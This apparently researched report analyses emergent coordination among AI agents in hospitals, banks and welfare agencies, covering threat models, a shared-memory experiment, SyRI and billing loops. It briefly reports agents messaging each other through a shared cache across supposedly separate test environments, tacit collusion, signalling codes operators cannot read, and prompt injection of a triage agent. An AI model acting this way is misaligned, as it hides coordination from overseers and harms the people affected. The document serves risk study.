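# Emergent coordination among networked AI systems in healthcare, finance and government: scenarios, methods and limits

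## What emergent coordination means and how a threat model is built

Hospitals, banks and government offices increasingly leave decisions to AI systems, some of which act on what the others produce. Many are AI agents, which send messages, file claims or place orders as well as producing text or scores. Emergent coordination occurs when several such agents come to act together without anyone having planned it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call a behaviour emergent when a whole made of interacting parts shows it but no part shows it alone. They exclude mere accumulation, such as a thousand unrelated errors. They also criticise developers for building and testing systems in isolation, which is a poor way to find problems that exist only between systems. The usual substitute is a threat model, an explicit account of how a harm could come about.

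### One case, four explanations

In an invented case, a woman loses her flat and moves into a hostel. The hospital's booking system writes to her old address, gets no reply, and reports her contact details as unreliable to an identity-checking service. Her bank uses the same service, and its fraud system freezes her account. The benefits office's system then finds that a payment has bounced and suspends her claim. She can't pay the fare to her dialysis appointment and misses it, even though the hospital, bank and benefits systems all followed their instructions.

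Told this way, the case is a cascade, in which an error spreads because each system relies on the one before it. But someone who saw only the three decisions could not rule out other explanations. All three organisations may license the same underlying model, which gives hostel addresses a bad score. The decisions would then be correlated behaviour, and the systems would have had no effect on one another. Another possibility is mutual adjustment without messages, in which the bank's system and the benefits system learned from each other's decisions over months. The bank would have tightened its rules for people whose claims stop, and the benefits office would have tightened its rules for people whose accounts freeze. Or the agents may have exchanged messages and agreed to release no money until the hospital's agent confirms an address.

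The outcome for the woman is the same each time. The remedy isn't, so it is worth knowing what evidence would separate the four.

| Pattern | What the records would hold | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated behaviour | A common model, data source or signal; no traffic between the systems | Cut every link and the refusals continue; give one organisation a different model and its refusals change |
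| Cascade | Decisions in a fixed order, each resting on the one before | Correct the first error and the later ones vanish; correct the last and the earlier ones stay |
| Mutual adjustment without messages | Each system's behaviour shifting after the other's, over many rounds | Hold one system's behaviour fixed and the other stops drifting |
| Coordination through messages | Requests, replies or notes that one agent wrote and another used | Block the channel, change nothing else, and the joint action stops |

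Timing alone is weak evidence of coordination. Hammond and colleagues point out that a common cause can correlate two decisions, just as communication can, and that trading agents may all sell in the same minute because they read the same signal and follow similar strategies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise treats cascading failures and "monoculture collapse" as separate failure modes.

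Cascades are the easiest of the four to demonstrate. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and asked it the same factual questions after each rewrite. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a decline that small errors could add up to without any single rewrite going badly wrong.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far of coordination proper. Each run gave four language-model agents one shared store of saved notes, which the prompt described to each agent as part of its own workspace. No prompt mentioned other agents. One agent had to find the digit sum of 659838 and another the digit sum of 861298, and both had to report the product, 39 times 34, though neither had the other's number. Both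 submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When the researchers instead gave each agent a private store with an identical interface, the count fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. The models and prompts had not changed, so the earlier successes must have come from sharing the store rather than from agents merely thinking alike.

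The experiment also shows how a careless count can overstate coordination. In one run, the two remaining agents, working on unrelated problems, both saved a result under the name "eighth_term". One read back the other's 77, noted that it was incorrect, and submitted its own answer of 52. The log correctly records that one agent read another's work, but the submitted answer did not depend on it.

The line between the last two rows of the table is also less sharp than it looks. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave their agents no way to send messages, but the agents coordinated through traces left in a shared medium, a process that biologists studying termite nests named stigmergy. The researchers could not tell from their counts whether an agent wrote its note for others to find. Hammond and colleagues expect the legal distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit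 collusion, where they don't, to be similarly hard to apply to AI agents.

### What "without explicit programming" leaves open

In emergent coordination, no code or prompt contains an instruction for the systems to act jointly, and the people in charge have not agreed to make them do so. It can still have human causes and be foreseeable.

Training can produce coordination that nobody specified. Hammond and colleagues note that pricing and trading agents may learn that collusion is profitable, whatever their developers intended. Incentives can produce it too. If the bank scores its system on fraud losses and the benefits office scores its own on wrongful payments, and neither counts wrongful refusals, both systems will drift towards refusing. Shared infrastructure can also enable coordination. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in supposedly separate test environments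 left messages for each other in a shared cache built to store software packages.

In the shared-store experiment, the researchers did not program the agents to coordinate, but small choices of wording supplied much of what coordination needed. The prompt included the line "check your workspace again before submitting", which is ordinary advice to be thorough. In both versions, agents running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs with that line and in 1 of 50 after the researchers deleted it. The task text also named the two halves of the calculation C_A and C_B, so each agent knew what to look for.

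The choice of model also mattered. In the original version, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 read each other's entries in all 40 valid runs, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. An operator who gets a clean result with one model therefore has little evidence of how another will behave.

None of this requires malice. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue that agents that each act in line with their goals may still produce unwanted behaviour together. For example, AI agents used by governments could accidentally disclose citizens' data.

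### Failure modes and risk factors

The four patterns describe how systems come to act alike or together, but not what goals the agents have or whether their cooperation would be desirable. Hammond and colleagues use those two questions to sort failures into three modes.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same outcome. To demonstrate it, researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Most of the failures in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) also came from mismatched assumptions about the shared convention. For example, some agents ranked cat before dog and on before off, so they used a lit lamp to mean "cat", while others read off and on as 0 and 1,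 so they used an unlit lamp. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents running Qwen3 often recognised in their reasoning that the group was oscillating but still failed to settle.

Conflict is failure among agents whose aims only partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in which someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In collusion, agents cooperate when other people need them to compete, as sellers in a market should. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse.

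Behind the failure modes stand seven risk factors, which can overlap:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something relevant that another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their links alters the behaviour of the whole, errors travel, or agents built on one model fail together;
- selection pressures, where training or the market favours undesirable traits such as deceptiveness;
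- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops, cycles or abrupt shifts;
- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or bind themselves so firmly that nobody can undo a mistake;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security, where the connections themselves open new routes for attack.

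The evidence for these is uneven. The group wrote in February 2025 that it knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents, and called its discussion of it speculative.

The case of the woman in the hostel does not fit well into any of the three failure modes. The systems that harmed her were not competing, and they had no shared goal that they failed to achieve. Hammond and colleagues use risk factors to cover failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from agents competently pursuing their objectives. Her case belongs under one of these factors, network effects. An analyst who looked only for collusion or conflict between agents would miss it.

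### Accidents from ordinary faults

The theory of this kind of harm long predates networked AI systems. *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's summary of the theory he first published in 1984, starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its equipment, procedures, operators and safeguards. Such failures are usually tolerable, but not in a system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with no slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argues that an occasional serious accident in such a system is "normal", meaning that it is built into the system, though it may be very rare.

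His model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together the failures produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, and over half the core melted.

Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can always find a substitute for an absent teacher. Perrow lists hospitals and banking as both complex and tightly coupled, and welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled. A benefits office is loosely coupled because a clerk can wait, telephone, or reverse a decision. Software that suspends a claim minutes after a payment bounces removes that slack, so Perrow's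 classification may not fit an office that uses it.

Not everyone accepts Perrow's pessimism. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on a US government patient-safety site, reports that writers on health care cite him less often than they cite high-reliability theory, which emphasizes training and learning from experience. The year 2000 computer problem caused many failures, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow himself concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. His theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely tied to one another. Anyone building a threat model therefore has to show that a hospital, a bank and a benefits office are tightly linked, not just that they exchange data. The theory also offers little on mutual adjustment, because components such as the valves in a power plant don't learn from each other.

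### The steps of a scenario-based threat model

A scenario is a specified sequence of events that an analyst uses to explore a threat; it is not a forecast. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that people who probe AI for weaknesses concentrate on single models and neglect what arises from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. Several of the questions it proposes for the planning and design stages also apply to networks. Building a threat model takes five steps.

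1. Draw the boundary. Decide which organisations, systems and people are inside, and name the harm. Majumdar and colleagues want stakeholders to say what they cannot allow a system to do, as well as what they want from it. In the hostel case the boundary has to take in the identity-checking service, which none of the three organisations might think to include.
2. List the systems and the links. For each system, write down what it reads, from whom, how fast it acts, and who can overrule it. Include the links nobody thinks of as links, such as a common supplier, a common underlying model or a shared cache.
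3. State the assumptions. The hostel case needs the bank to freeze accounts without a human check, and the benefits office to suspend a claim before anyone asks why the payment bounced. If either is false, there is no story.
4. Trace a path to the harm, with the condition that each step requires and the pattern it belongs to. Perrow has a warning about hindsight that applies here. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, and nobody inspects the plants that had both and ran safely. The analyst should ask why the same path doesn't injure everyone who moves house.
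5. Look for points of interruption. These depend on the pattern. A delay, or a fresh check of the address, can stop a cascade. It does nothing about correlated behaviour if the fresh check runs on the same model, and there Hammond and colleagues suggest diversifying the models. For stores that agents share, Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating them and logging their use. Every safeguard is also one more part that can fail, as Three Mile Island showed.

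### Arguing for the assumptions, or taking them as given

A threat model can state an assumption without defending it. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes two ways to deal with uncertainty in a threat model about the future. One can assess whether its claims about the future are plausible, or take them as true and ask how much risk follows. Bales calls the second kind of model conditional.

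His own threat model covers AI harms that make one another worse. It depends on three assumptions that he finds plausible enough to prepare for but does not argue for: that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to keep up, and that AI agents do not pursue their goals without limit. He compares the exercise to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention and need not prove that any will occur.

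Whether a threat model is conditional or unconditional changes what a critic has to challenge. Suppose someone objects that no bank would freeze an account on the basis of a hospital's undelivered letter. This is a serious objection to an unconditional version of the hostel case, and the author has to answer it with evidence about what banks do. If the case is conditional, the objection limits where the reasoning applies but leaves the reasoning itself intact. However, a conditional model can be sound at every step and still give no idea how likely the harm is, because it doesn't assess how likely its assumptions are. Estimating either likelihood is a separate problem. A reader who forgets that the model is conditional will take away a much stronger claim than the author made.

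Assumptions also go out of date. Bales finished his paper in February 2025 and asked readers to treat its survey of AI harms as a snapshot. Anyone using an older threat model should first check which of its assumptions still hold.

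## Government: benefit agencies that share a risk label

A benefits office, a tax authority and a housing department often deal with the same people, and each can save work by using what another has already found out. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents handle that exchange. One agency's agent scores a claimant as a high fraud risk. Other agencies receive the label without the reasons behind it, their own systems produce the same rating, and each agency treats the others' agreement as confirmation. The state ends up ranking its citizens, although no minister or parliament chose to. The paper calls this implicit social scoring, an evaluation of people that nobody designed but that still affects their chances in life.

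The authors work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin. They count serious damage to social values as a systemic risk, so a welfare system can pose one even if it never breaks down. They claim only that the harm is plausible, and they base much of their case on SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system.

### How the study builds its scenarios

Darius and colleagues collect 17 risks. Three come from working through types of emergence, six from published research, and four from each of two invented scenarios. The published research includes a simulation in which language-model agents had to share a resource without exhausting it. Even the best of 15 models had a survival rate below 54%. In another experiment, two agents that couldn't communicate chased each other around a grid instead of splitting up to collect items. The authors also draw on research on conventions that form among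 language models. The survey covers selected examples, and the authors say they worked partly from AI-written summaries of the papers, which they checked.

The other scenario is a smart grid in which AI agents run household appliances, pool spare electricity from many homes and trade power across borders. The trading agents herd and tacitly collude, but the longest chain of events concerns communication. The agents learn to signal to each other in codes that suit the task but that no operator can read, so operators struggle to tell normal traffic from an attack. An intruder who learns the code can feed in false signals, and a local fault may grow into a blackout. The welfare scenario requires only an ordinary mistake about one person, not an intruder.

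The paper introduces a notation called Agentology for drawing such systems. Its structure diagrams use separate symbols for predictable software, unpredictable software and people. Different line styles show whether one agent informs another, communicates with it, or coordinates with it through a change in the surroundings, such as a traffic light changing for drivers. Its process diagrams show events in order, with solid arrows leading to the next process and dashed arrows leading back to an earlier one. The upper rows show patterns that arise from the rows below.

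The dashed arrows matter most in a threat model because a chain that loops back can keep growing. But Darius and colleagues concede that Agentology has a syntax and no semantics. It defines how to draw a loop, but nobody can calculate from the drawing whether the loop will grow or die out.

They classify the loops using Fromm's 2005 typology of emergence, which sorts systems by the feedback from the whole to its parts.

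| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Example | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | A mechanical watch; waves on water | None, since the parts are rigid or passive |
| IIa | Reinforcing and inhibiting, in balance | People correct a language model's errors before the next model trains on them | Low; the system stays stable |
| IIb | Only reinforcing, or only inhibiting | Models train on one another's uncorrected errors | A likely source of systemic risk |
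| III | Many loops, often pulling against each other | Filter bubbles on social media | Possible; depends on the effect on the whole system |
| IV | Entirely new systems at several levels | Life; culture | Outside the study |

The risk therefore lies in types IIb and III. The typology helps an analyst decide which loops to look for, but the authors acknowledge that no one can predict the effect from structure alone.

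### From a score to a consensus

In this scenario, the authorities' agents check claims, pay benefits, ask for fresh evidence and look for fraud. Each citizen also has an agent, a "digital twin" that applies on her behalf for whatever the law entitles her to.

In the first stage, local evaluation, the citizen's agent submits her data and the agency's agent returns scores and a recommended action. The law may forbid the agency to use ethnicity, but a model can pick up proxies for it, such as postcodes, schooling and shopping habits, without anyone intending this. Deleting ethnicity from the training data doesn't prevent this. The mistake then persists because the developers can't easily see why the model scores as it does, and the claimant can't see which step of the process went against her.

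The next step is signal propagation, in which another agency's agent receives the score and treats "high risk" as a fact about the person, like her age or address. That agent has no access to the original data, the model or the model's error rate. Darius and colleagues say the first agency's guess becomes an administrative truth, and they compare the process to an information cascade, in which each person accepts a claim because others already have.

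Consensus formation follows, combining correlated behaviour with a cascade. The agencies use similar data and scoring methods, so a second system would probably reach the same result even without receiving the first one's label. Because it does receive the label, it also counts the match as support for its own analysis.

The scenario keeps some human supervisors, who handle appeals and unusual cases instead of ordinary files. Because they are busy, it is easiest for them to trust the agents, so their approval adds little independent evidence. The citizens' agents also adapt, learning which phrasing scores well and which data to withhold. An agency's agent may treat a very polished application as a sign of fraud, so each side's caution makes the other more wary. Better-off people can keep their agents separate from other data about them, but a family that relies on housing aid or subsidised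 music lessons cannot, because each programme leaves a record.

The weakest part of this scenario is the claim that the agencies' agents would develop shared norms about what looks suspicious. Darius and colleagues base it on a review of research into how norms form among artificial agents that imitate successful neighbours or punish those who deviate. Agencies could build benefits agents that do neither. Agencies that buy similar models and share data could also reach a false consensus without shared norms, so the cascade depends less on this claim than Darius and colleagues suggest.

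### One flag counted three times

The study does not quantify false consensus, but a hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them commit fraud. The agency's model flags 160 of the 200 fraudulent claimants (80%) and 980 of the 9,800 honest ones (10%). Of the 1,140 people flagged, 160 committed fraud, so one flag means a 14% chance of fraud.

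Now suppose three agencies each hold a flag on the same woman. If each had assessed her separately, using an equally accurate model whose errors had nothing to do with the others' errors, the three flags would be strong evidence. A flag is eight times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest claimant (80% against 10%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of fraud by eight. The starting odds are 2 to 98:

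2/98 × 8 × 8 × 8 ≈ 10.4

Odds of 10.4 to 1 are a probability of 91%.

If the second and third agencies copied the first one's flag, the calculation is wrong. Everyone who has one flag now has three, so the group still contains 1,140 people, of whom 160 are fraudsters, and the chance that a flagged person is a fraudster is still 14%. Officials who believed the 91% figure would expect about 100 honest people in the group, but there are 980. A fourth copy would raise the mistaken figure to 99% without adding any information.

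A rule such as "suspend payment when three agencies report a concern" also treats the reports as independent, so the mistake can happen even if no official does this calculation.

Real agencies are likely to fall somewhere between copying and full independence. Suppose the second agency runs its own model on the same data, and it flags 95% of the fraudsters the first model caught but also 90% of the honest people the first model flagged. The second flag raises the chance that a person committed fraud from 14% to just under 15%. A second model is useful only if it clears many of the people the first model wrongly flagged. An agency that receives a label should therefore know which analysis produced it, and count that analysis only once even if the label arrives from several agencies.

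### From a consensus to a ranking

Once the agencies agree on someone's risk label, it starts to determine what that person gets. Darius and colleagues call this stage discriminatory resource allocation. The agencies inspect people marked high risk and may require less paperwork from those marked low risk. As in the hostel case, nobody counts wrongful refusals, so each refusal looks like a saving.

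Inspecting a district more often can also make it look riskier than it is. If inspectors visit 900 households in one district and 100 in another, and 2% of households in each commit fraud, they will find about 18 cases in the first and 2 in the second. A model that learns from case counts alone will send them back to the first district. Dividing cases by visits would fix this simple version of the problem, but it is harder to fix when inspectors also look more closely at people they already suspect.

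By this point the ranking of claimants exists in who waits, who gets a home visit and who is approved with little checking, and no office needs to keep it as a list.

In the next stage, marginalisation, some people respond to the extra scrutiny by moving house, and others stop applying for benefits. The system takes in these changes as new data, and a sudden move may look like odd behaviour that confirms the risk label. An agency that sees fewer applications may conclude that fewer people need help and cut the budget. Recorded dependence on benefits then falls while hardship in the district gets worse.

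The last stage is a loss of trust. Officials see that staff and software followed the procedure and conclude that the decisions were fair, while claimants, who get no reasons, conclude that they were arbitrary. Both sides have evidence for their view, so further contact makes matters worse. Some citizens withdraw, and their agents may withdraw for them, a risk the authors call emergent distrust. They also predict that people will lose the means to argue with the state about who deserves what, which they call democratic erosion.

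The paper's evidence for this last stage, Australia's Robodebt scheme, only partly supports it. The scheme damaged public trust, and a Royal Commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". But the paper classifies it as a simpler kind of automated decision-making than the interacting agents in its scenario. Robodebt therefore shows that automation can reduce citizens' trust in their government, but not whether interaction between agents would reduce it further.

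The paper places the later stages in Fromm's type III, where reinforcing and inhibiting loops meet. Nearly all the loops it describes in detail are reinforcing, which looks more like type IIb. The main inhibiting force it describes is public protest, which comes from outside the agents.

### Where SyRI's labels went

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and labour law. DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities had used it to draw up lists of suspects, and that its risk profiles drew on people already caught. Dutch agencies had linked records before SyRI. In a project that began in 2005, officials used water companies' consumption figures as evidence of who lived in the homes of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

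The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes that history and the rules SyRI ran under. Two or more public bodies could jointly ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI. Eligible bodies included municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service and the agencies responsible for employee and social insurance. The Minister combined and analysed their files, then issued a risk report on any person or company that seemed worth investigating.

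Labels could therefore pass between parts of the state, but they came from a single ministry, which produced the report and could send it to the bodies that had requested the analysis. The police and the Public Prosecution Service could also ask for a report if their legal duties required it. These rules do not describe one agency scoring a claimant and another adopting the score as its own. Several bodies could still hold copies of the same report, which is all that the error in the worked example requires.

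The legislation defined a risk report as including the risk analysis, made up of "coherently presented data" from SyRI. In the scenario, the next agency typically receives only the words "high risk". An official who has some of the underlying data can more easily question the label, though perhaps not much more easily if nobody can check how the system arrived at it.

Darius and colleagues go further than these rules, writing that SyRI's labels were not confined to their original purpose and could go to other agencies and automated systems, such as those of employment services or tax authorities. Their source is a brief to the court by Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and a critic of the system. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), his brief described SyRI as a significant potential threat to human rights, especially those of the poorest.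 The legislation also named tax fraud as one of SyRI's targets, so sending a report to the tax authority was not necessarily a departure from its original purpose.

Rules about who may receive a report are also poor evidence of what recipients do with it. They don't show whether, for example, a tax official opened an investigation and closed it a week later or entered "high risk" into another scoring system, as the scenario supposes.

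The rules also contained limits that the scenario leaves out. A body could use a report for at most two years and had to keep it confidential. Within 20 months of the project's start, it also had to tell the Minister what the report had led to. This feedback went to the Minister, so an agency that had cleared someone would not have informed the other agencies by submitting it. People could ask whether the register held a report on them, but nobody told them separately after an investigation, so they first had to suspect that a report existed.

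### What the court decided

In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The court found that the legislation did not fairly balance fighting fraud against protecting privacy, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

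Çapkurt and Schuurmans report in *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, a Dutch commentary on the SyRI case, that the court agreed with the State that the government should use new technology against fraud. Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal.

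Privacy First also says that SyRI discriminated against and stigmatised people, and Darius and colleagues call it a prime example of institutionalised algorithmic discrimination. In its own summary, the court gave a narrower reason for its ruling, that outsiders could not adequately see or check what the system did. That reason leaves open whether SyRI discriminated, so the ruling is good support for the scenario's assumptions about opacity but weaker support for those about proxies. It was also an outside intervention, made six years after the legislation took effect.

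### Documented steps and assumed ones

The Dutch record supports the scenario unevenly.

| Stage | Documented for SyRI | Assumed in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Local evaluation | A ministry linked agencies' files and picked out people to investigate | An agent assesses each application, and another agent applies for the citizen |
| Signal propagation | Several bodies could receive the same report, with its analysis | Software at the next agency reads a bare label as fact |
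| Consensus formation | The participating bodies drew on one shared analysis | Each system counts the others' verdicts as confirmation |
| Resource allocation | Most projects concentrated on particular neighbourhoods | The results feed into the next round of scores and deepen the bias |
| Marginalisation | People complained of being treated as second-class citizens, as Darius and colleagues recount | People stop applying, and agencies cut budgets in response |
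| Loss of trust | Campaigners sued and won | Citizens' agents abandon the system |

The entry on resource allocation has the firmest figures. Between 2008 and 2014, SyRI or its precursors were used in 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects. Of the 21 that were complete, 19 took a neighbourhood-based approach. Of the five SyRI projects launched from 2015, four had names that referred to particular neighbourhoods or, in one case, to "vulnerable neighbourhoods". The Minister said the neighbourhood projects aimed to improve living conditions and also offered care to people who avoided it. Whatever the motive, the authorities were more likely to notice a fraudster in one of those neighbourhoods than one elsewhere. SyRI's profiles drew on people already caught, so part of the feedback loop was in place, but there is no evidence that the new cases changed later scores.

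The assumptions about agents are further from current practice. In December 2025 Darius and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no welfare system yet used multiple interacting agents. They expect this to change because such agents could save work. Their evidence of harm comes from simpler automated systems, including a French benefits algorithm, a British model for advance payments of Universal Credit, and a screening tool for child-welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These examples make a biased or opaque first score quite believable, but they can't show how agents would treat one another's scores.

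To settle the matter, researchers would need a log showing that one agency's model used another agency's label as an input, and a later decision that changes when someone removes the label. SyRI's register of risk reports covered only the start of that sequence. An agency that buys AI agents could require records of the rest in the contract, by having every label include the name of the analysis that produced it and an expiry date.

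## Healthcare: triage chains and the contest between hospital and insurer AI

An emergency department makes several decisions about a patient within minutes, and many of them can depend on one X-ray. In *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, Athni (2026) imagines a trauma centre that uses three AI agents for some of these decisions. Agent A reads X-rays of the long bones and classifies any fracture. It sends the label simultaneously to agent B, which decides who gets a room first, and agent C, which helps with triage and allocates the department's resources. If A labels a complex fracture as simple, B and C both act on the mistake, and the patient may wait while less urgent cases go ahead.

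This is a cascade, because correcting A's label would remove both later errors. Athni adds that the agents may reinforce each other's decisions, but in the chain he describes, B and C both read A and neither reads the other. Reinforcement would need another link. For example, C could read B's queue for rooms, or a nurse could see two screens agree and take the second as confirmation of the first, as the benefit agencies did with their shared label. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven ethical problems in 21 papers, including clinicians deferring to agents that agree. Eight of the papers were reviews, so the list is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how often these problems occur.

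An attacker could exploit the same connections. Athni warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If such an instruction changed A's output, B and C would receive what looked like an ordinary fracture label.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose agent A misreads 50 scans in a month, and each label then passes through two checks. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If each check examines the X-ray afresh and catches 60% of the errors, and a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, few errors survive:

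50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8

Now suppose each check starts from A's label and looks only for something that contradicts it. Such a check might catch 10% of the errors, which leaves about 40:

50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5

It would take 18 checks of this weaker kind to get the number below 8.

Even two fresh checks may miss the same 20 scans if they run on the same image model.

Athni recommends that the on-call radiologist look at the scan both before and after seeing A's classification. The first look is probably more useful, because a radiologist who has already seen the word "simple" may search less hard for a complex fracture. A single radiologist who catches 60% of the errors misses 20, half as many as two checks that rely on the label. But reading every scan first saves the radiologist no time, so managers will be tempted to keep only the second look.

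### Extrapolating from Moltbook

Athni takes his evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, where he says agents repeated one another's misleading posts. His commentary contains no hospital data. He acknowledges that critics attribute many of Moltbook's most sensational discussions to human prompting, but still considers it a useful proof of concept.

The strength of this analogy depends on the causes that the two settings share. The triage chain and Moltbook share only one, since in both an agent accepts another agent's output without checking it. An engineer could find that weakness in a diagram of the hospital's software without knowing about Moltbook, so the platform adds little support to the triage scenario. Moltbook also can't supply an error rate for hospitals, because its agents write free text with no fixed task, whereas agent A produces one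 kind of label, which a surgeon may later discover was wrong.

Other parts of the commentary depend more heavily on Moltbook. Athni reports that some agents there became leaders and others followers, though he allows that humans may have tampered with the results. He suggests that a triage agent might similarly start to override the agents before and after it, or that an agent allocating intensive-care beds might learn from other agents' decisions to favour certain groups of patients. The bed example is plausible without Moltbook, since any model trained on past allocations can learn their biases. The triage example is harder to believe, because an agent can override another only if it has the access to do so, and contests for status on a social network are little evidence of what access agents would have in a hospital.

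Evidence from hospitals' own agents would be better, but there is little of it. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) catalogued 29 agents for care, administration and research. It graded 20 as having no peer-reviewed evaluation, including one that tracks bed availability and three that handle insurers' approvals. It graded none as having a prospective study of its effect on clinical work.

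An upstream signal can change quickly. Alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. An agent that assigned beds using those alerts would have received many more of them without any change to its own settings.

### How the claims contest could feed itself

In American medical billing, the hospital and the insurer each have a reason to respond to what the other does, unlike agent A in the triage chain, which reads X-rays the same way whatever B does. A hospital or practice turns each visit into codes, and the insurer pays according to the code. For many treatments the insurer also requires approval in advance, called prior authorisation. The hospital earns more by documenting and coding more fully, while the insurer saves money by refusing claims or downcoding them (paying for a cheaper code than the one billed).

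Both sides now use AI for this work. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted that "their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth," as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’*.

The core of the following loop comes from the medical billing appendix of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026).

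1. A hospital installs an AI scribe, which listens to visits and writes the notes. Fuller notes support higher codes. Some of the increase pays for care that the hospital used to leave off its bills, and some comes from exploiting ambiguous rules.
2. The insurer's costs rise, so its software denies or downcodes more claims.
3. The hospital's software learns which wording gets paid, and its notes change.
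4. The insurer retrains its model on the new claims. Wording that once marked out a sicker patient no longer does, so the model becomes stricter.
5. The hospital's software adapts to the stricter model, and the loop returns to step 3.

The appendix applies a model to billing but contains no claims data. All of the paper's experiments take place in simulated financial markets.

In the model, S is the current level of billing, and F is the level that accurate coding and valid denials would produce. Each agent on either side pushes S up or down by an amount with two parts:

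push = λ(F − S) + r

The first part is corrective, such as when a hospital agent bills for care it had left out or an insurer agent rejects a padded claim. λ (lambda) determines how strongly the agent responds to the gap. The remainder, r, covers everything else the agent does, including exploiting a vague rule. The new S is the old S plus the average push.

If the agents' remainders were unrelated, they would largely cancel out in a big enough group. They don't cancel if many hospital agents share a habit, such as associating a particular diagnostic code with a good payment. For N agents whose remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average remainder is:

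(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 for ten agents and just over 0.30 for a thousand. If the thousand agents were uncorrelated, it would be 0.001.

Ross and colleagues argue that more capable software could make this worse. A better hospital agent would bill clear cases more accurately, but it would also find more ambiguities to exploit. In the most dangerous case, hospitals' agents inflate bills together while insurers' agents refuse them together, and testing either side alone would not reveal the problem.

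Ross and colleagues describe in words the loop in which each side learns from the other, but their model has no equation for it, so nobody can calculate whether the contest escalates or settles down. They also define r to average zero, so the variance formula describes swings in billing. Representing a steady upward push would require an extra term.

Using a single S can also hide harm. Suppose a visit is properly worth $100, a hospital's software codes it at $110, and the insurer cuts all claims for that kind of visit by 9% in response. The hospital receives about $100, which looks correct. A small practice with no AI scribe bills the correct $100 and receives $91. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) raises the same concern about providers that haven't adopted these tools, who are disproportionately small, rural or independent.

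### What the surveys and studies measured

The widely repeated figure that 84% of large American health insurers use AI comes from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators. Of the 93 companies that answered, 78 said they used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance business. The definition was broad enough to include generalised linear models, a statistical technique much older than language models, and the uses included sales and marketing.

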